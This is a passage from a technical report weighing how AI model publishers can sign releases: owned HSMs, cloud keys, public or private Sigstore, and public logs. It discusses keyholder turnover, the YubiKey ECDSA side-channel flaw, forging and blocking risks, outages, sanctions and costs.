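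Kukkonen (2024), a Google engineer who maintains tuf-on-ci, acknowledged "multiple incompatibility incidents" when explaining why Sigstore rewrote its root-signing tools. A model publisher that distributes a single certificate in a common format has fewer ways to run into such incompatibilities.

Keyholders have changed less often than planned. Lorenc expected an average term of about a year and a half, which would have meant about nine replacements by March 2024. The signing record shows only one, when Joshua Lock replaced Hinds in July 2022. The other four keyholders were still serving in March 2024. Sigstore's *Issues* includes a January 2023 proposal to evaluate term limits.

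Keyholders changed employers more often than they were replaced. By March 2024, Callaway was signing with a Google address and Lorenc with one from Chainguard, a company that sells secured container images. Job changes like these could eventually put three keyholders in the same company without any change to the root, so a publisher that chooses keyholders for their independence should check each year where they work.

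### The flaw in older YubiKeys

In September 2024, the security company NinjaLab published a way to copy elliptic-curve private keys from YubiKeys. The flaw was in a software library from the chip maker Infineon. It had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme for security products.

The token generates a secret one-time number *k* for each ECDSA signature. The signature contains two numbers, *r* and *s*, where *s* = (*h* + *rd*) / *k*, *h* is the digest and *d* is the private key. Someone who learns *k* can rearrange this to get *d* = (*sk* − *h*) / *r*. With toy values of *h* = 3, *r* = 5, *s* = 12 and *k* = 4, the private key is (12 × 4 − 3) / 5 = 9. The Infineon library's processing time varied slightly with *k*, and NinjaLab recovered the secret by recording the chip's electromagnetic signals.

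The attacker needs the token in hand for a few minutes to make the recording. SC World put the cost of the equipment at about $11,000, and NCC Group's *Adventures in EM Side Channel Attacks* explains how another team repeated the attack within two weeks. For the kind of signing key that Sigstore's keyholders use, the attacker also needs the PIN, according to Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024).

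Anyone with a keyholder's token and PIN can already sign a false root file. The flaw also lets them copy the key and return the token before the keyholder notices it is missing. To take over Sigstore's root, they would have to copy the keys of three keyholders who live and work in different places. This makes the attack improbable, but all five keyholders used tokens from one manufacturer, so the flaw weakened several tokens at once.

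The flaw affects YubiKey 5 tokens with firmware older than 5.7 and YubiHSM 2 devices with firmware older than 2.4.0. Oxide and CalyxOS used the YubiHSM 2 in their ceremonies. Yubico doesn't allow firmware updates on its tokens and did not start a replacement programme. Owners can switch to RSA or Ed25519 keys, which this attack does not affect, or buy new hardware.

In *yubikey updates*, Sigstore maintainer jku believed the flaw affected some or all of the keyholders' tokens and recommended phasing them out, though not urgently. Another contributor, haydentherapper, agreed and suggested getting newer YubiKeys to the keyholders before the next signing event. They preferred to keep ECDSA because Ed25519 had caused trouble in Ruby software and RSA would make the files much larger. In February 2025, jku moved the task from the eleventh root file to the twelfth.

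It is unclear whether all the keyholders have replaced their tokens. Outsiders can compare the public keys in successive root files, but a new key does not prove that the hardware is new. jku explains in *Add (yubi)key authenticity validation* that the move to tuf-on-ci removed the scripts that proved a key was on a genuine YubiKey. A publisher with its own HSM could avoid this uncertainty by announcing when it has replaced an affected device and including the manufacturer's proof that the new key is inside the replacement.

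### Who can forge or block a release

The table shows who could make users accept a false release ("forge") and who could stop the publisher from signing a genuine one ("block"). It applies to a publisher whose HSM is offline and whose staff sign in person.

| Party | Own HSM | Own key in a cloud service | Public Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signing staff | Forge or block | Forge or block | Forge or block |
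| Maker of the HSM or tokens | A flaw could expose the key | A flaw could expose the key | A flaw could expose the root keys |
| Login provider | Neither | Forge or block | Forge or block |
| Cloud provider | Neither | Forge or block | Delay updates to the trusted keys |
| Operators of Sigstore's certificate authority and logs | Neither | Neither | Forge or block |
| Sigstore's root keyholders | Neither | Neither | Any three can forge |
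| Website that gives users the public key or expected identity | Forge for new users | Forge for new users | Forge for new users |

Signing with an offline HSM relies on the fewest outsiders. However, many publishers put their HSM behind an online signing service, as Red Hat did with a service that used its company logins. If an outside company runs those logins, it has as much power over the HSM as it would over a cloud key.

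Public Sigstore relies on the most outside parties, but its public logs give it the best chance of exposing a forgery. However, according to Sigstore's security model, misbehaviour by its own certificate authority or log could go undetected if no outsiders monitor the logs.

### Testing independence in practice

A customer without an internet connection can verify either kind of signature. Verifying a held-key signature requires only a saved certificate. Keyless bundles can include everything needed for an offline check, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*, except a file of Sigstore's trusted keys, which the customer must already have. Sigstore's *package tuf* recommends giving that file directly to software on isolated networks.

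The file goes out of date, though. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes a log that opened in October 2025 and will close to new entries after its 2026 successor starts. A customer whose file predates a new log needs a newer file to check models recorded in that log. A publisher's root certificate can stay the same for ten years, but the isolated customer would not find out if someone stole the root key.

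**A provider outage** would rarely delay a release. OpenSSF, the foundation that hosts Sigstore, announced a target of 99.5% uptime, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year, and Sigstore reported meeting it in 2024. At that uptime, a publisher with four releases at random times would have about a 2% chance of having to postpone at least one. The 3-of-5 quorum in the earlier example was unavailable 0.86% of the time, so the publisher's own keyholders might delay more releases than Sigstore would. The login provider can also fail, but a laboratory can usually wait a day to release a model.

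**A suspended account** is more disruptive. Users check a keyless signature against an expected identity, such as a GitHub account. If GitHub suspends that account, older signatures remain valid, but the publisher has to persuade every user to accept a new identity. In 2025, Chainguard voluntarily switched from signing customers' images under its GitHub account to signing them under its own identity. All customers who checked signatures had to change their settings. Chainguard offered the new signatures in advance and postponed the switch to 9 July. After a suspension, a publisher would not have this overlap between old and new signatures.

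IBM avoids most of this risk by verifying its staff's identities through its own login service, though Sigstore could stop accepting that service. A publisher that keeps its signing key in the cloud would also be unable to sign if its cloud account were suspended, but an offline root could certify a new key elsewhere without users having to change anything.

**Sanctions** could cut a publisher off from several services at once. No publisher appears to have reported losing access to Sigstore this way, so the size of the risk is a matter of judgement. In 2024, Sigstore's on-call staff came from Chainguard, GitHub, Google, Red Hat and Stacklok. Most of these companies are American, and a US government order could require them to refuse service. A Chinese laboratory therefore has a stronger reason than a Californian one to hold its own key. Its HSM would keep signing under sanctions, although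 the laboratory might lose the manufacturer's support and access to American model hubs.

A thief with a stolen login can produce valid signatures through either Sigstore or a cloud key, but a login alone isn't enough to sign with an offline HSM that staff must fetch from a safe. This is the clearest security benefit of holding the key, and the publisher loses it by connecting the HSM to an online signing service.

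A publisher with its own key can also change signature methods when it chooses. Sigstore deliberately used only one elliptic curve in most of its software, and Trail of Bits spent two years helping it support others. Users of the public service still have to wait for Sigstore to protect its certificates and logs against quantum computers. *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) compares adding a second signature to each certificate with using one quantum-resistant signature for a whole batch.

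### Running a private Sigstore

An organisation can run its own copy of Sigstore to use short-lived keys and a signing log without relying on the public service. *Sigstore in an Isolated Environment* (Petrov, 2026) describes doing this for container images. The setup required a certificate authority, a certificate log, a signature log, database software for the logs, a login service and a server to distribute the trusted keys.

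The core services were fairly easy to install, but distributing the keys was not. One ready-made server created new root keys every time it restarted, so users would have had to trust a new root each time. Another recorded file hashes with BLAKE2, which Cosign could not use. Even after Petrov had signing and verification working, Kyverno, a program that blocks unsigned images, could not read his files. He fixed Kyverno's code and contributed fixes to Sigstore's installation files and the key server. He began researching the project at the start of 2026 and published his account in August.

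Petrov doesn't say how many hours he spent. If set-up took 200 hours, averaged over five years, and upkeep took 100 hours a year, staff time would cost $14,000 a year at the earlier rate, plus the servers. That is nearly twice the estimate for two owned HSMs.

The organisation also has to protect its own root. A June 2026 status page from Thomson Reuters (2026) shows a root managed with tuf-on-ci that has one signer and needs one signature. It is unclear from the page what the root protects, so a single signer may be adequate. But if that person loses the key, nobody can sign the next version of the root.

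A small quorum can make ordinary software flaws more dangerous. OSV's *CVE-2026-24137* (2026) describes a flaw in an old Sigstore client that let a malicious set of trusted files write elsewhere on the user's computer. According to NixOS's security tracker, users of public Sigstore were unaffected because a quorum checks its files. With a single signer, one stolen key could have been enough for the attack.

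A private Sigstore is most useful for signing internal checkpoints, where the organisation controls every computer that verifies them. Outside users would have to install its root before they could verify a release, and they would gain little over saving the publisher's own certificate. A log run by the publisher is also weak evidence to anyone who suspects the publisher.

### Adding a public log to a held key

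A publisher can keep its release key in an HSM and record each signature in Sigstore's public log. The model-signing tool does not log signatures made with held keys, but Cosign can sign any file and log the result. Trail of Bits notes that Cosign's file-signing command accepts users' own keys, and Sigstore's *Hardware Tokens* covers keys on YubiKeys. The publisher could make its usual OMS bundle, sign the bundle with Cosign, and publish the log proof beside it.

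If a thief steals the release key in June 2030 and the publisher discovers the theft in August, the publisher can tell users to keep trusting signatures logged before June. The thief can backdate a signature but can't insert an earlier entry into the log. Sigstore's operators could falsify a time more easily by a few days than by several years, so the publisher should set the cutoff a few days early.

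The log exposes a stolen key only if users' software requires a log entry, because otherwise the thief can sign without making one. But if an entry is required, users again need Sigstore's trusted keys, and a log outage can delay a release. The publisher can make the entry optional, so that isolated customers need only the certificate and users who check the log get extra protection. Sigstore charges nothing for the entries. Spending ten hours a year comparing them with the release list would cost about $1,000, and an automatic alert could do most of that work.

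Sigsum is a smaller public log for publishers that hold their own keys, and it doesn't issue certificates or check logins. Each user's software follows a policy that lists the logs and outside witnesses it accepts. In November 2025, Sigsum (2025) released tools that let people choose a policy by name, but both built-in policies were for testing. A model publisher would have had to write its own policy and distribute it with its public key.
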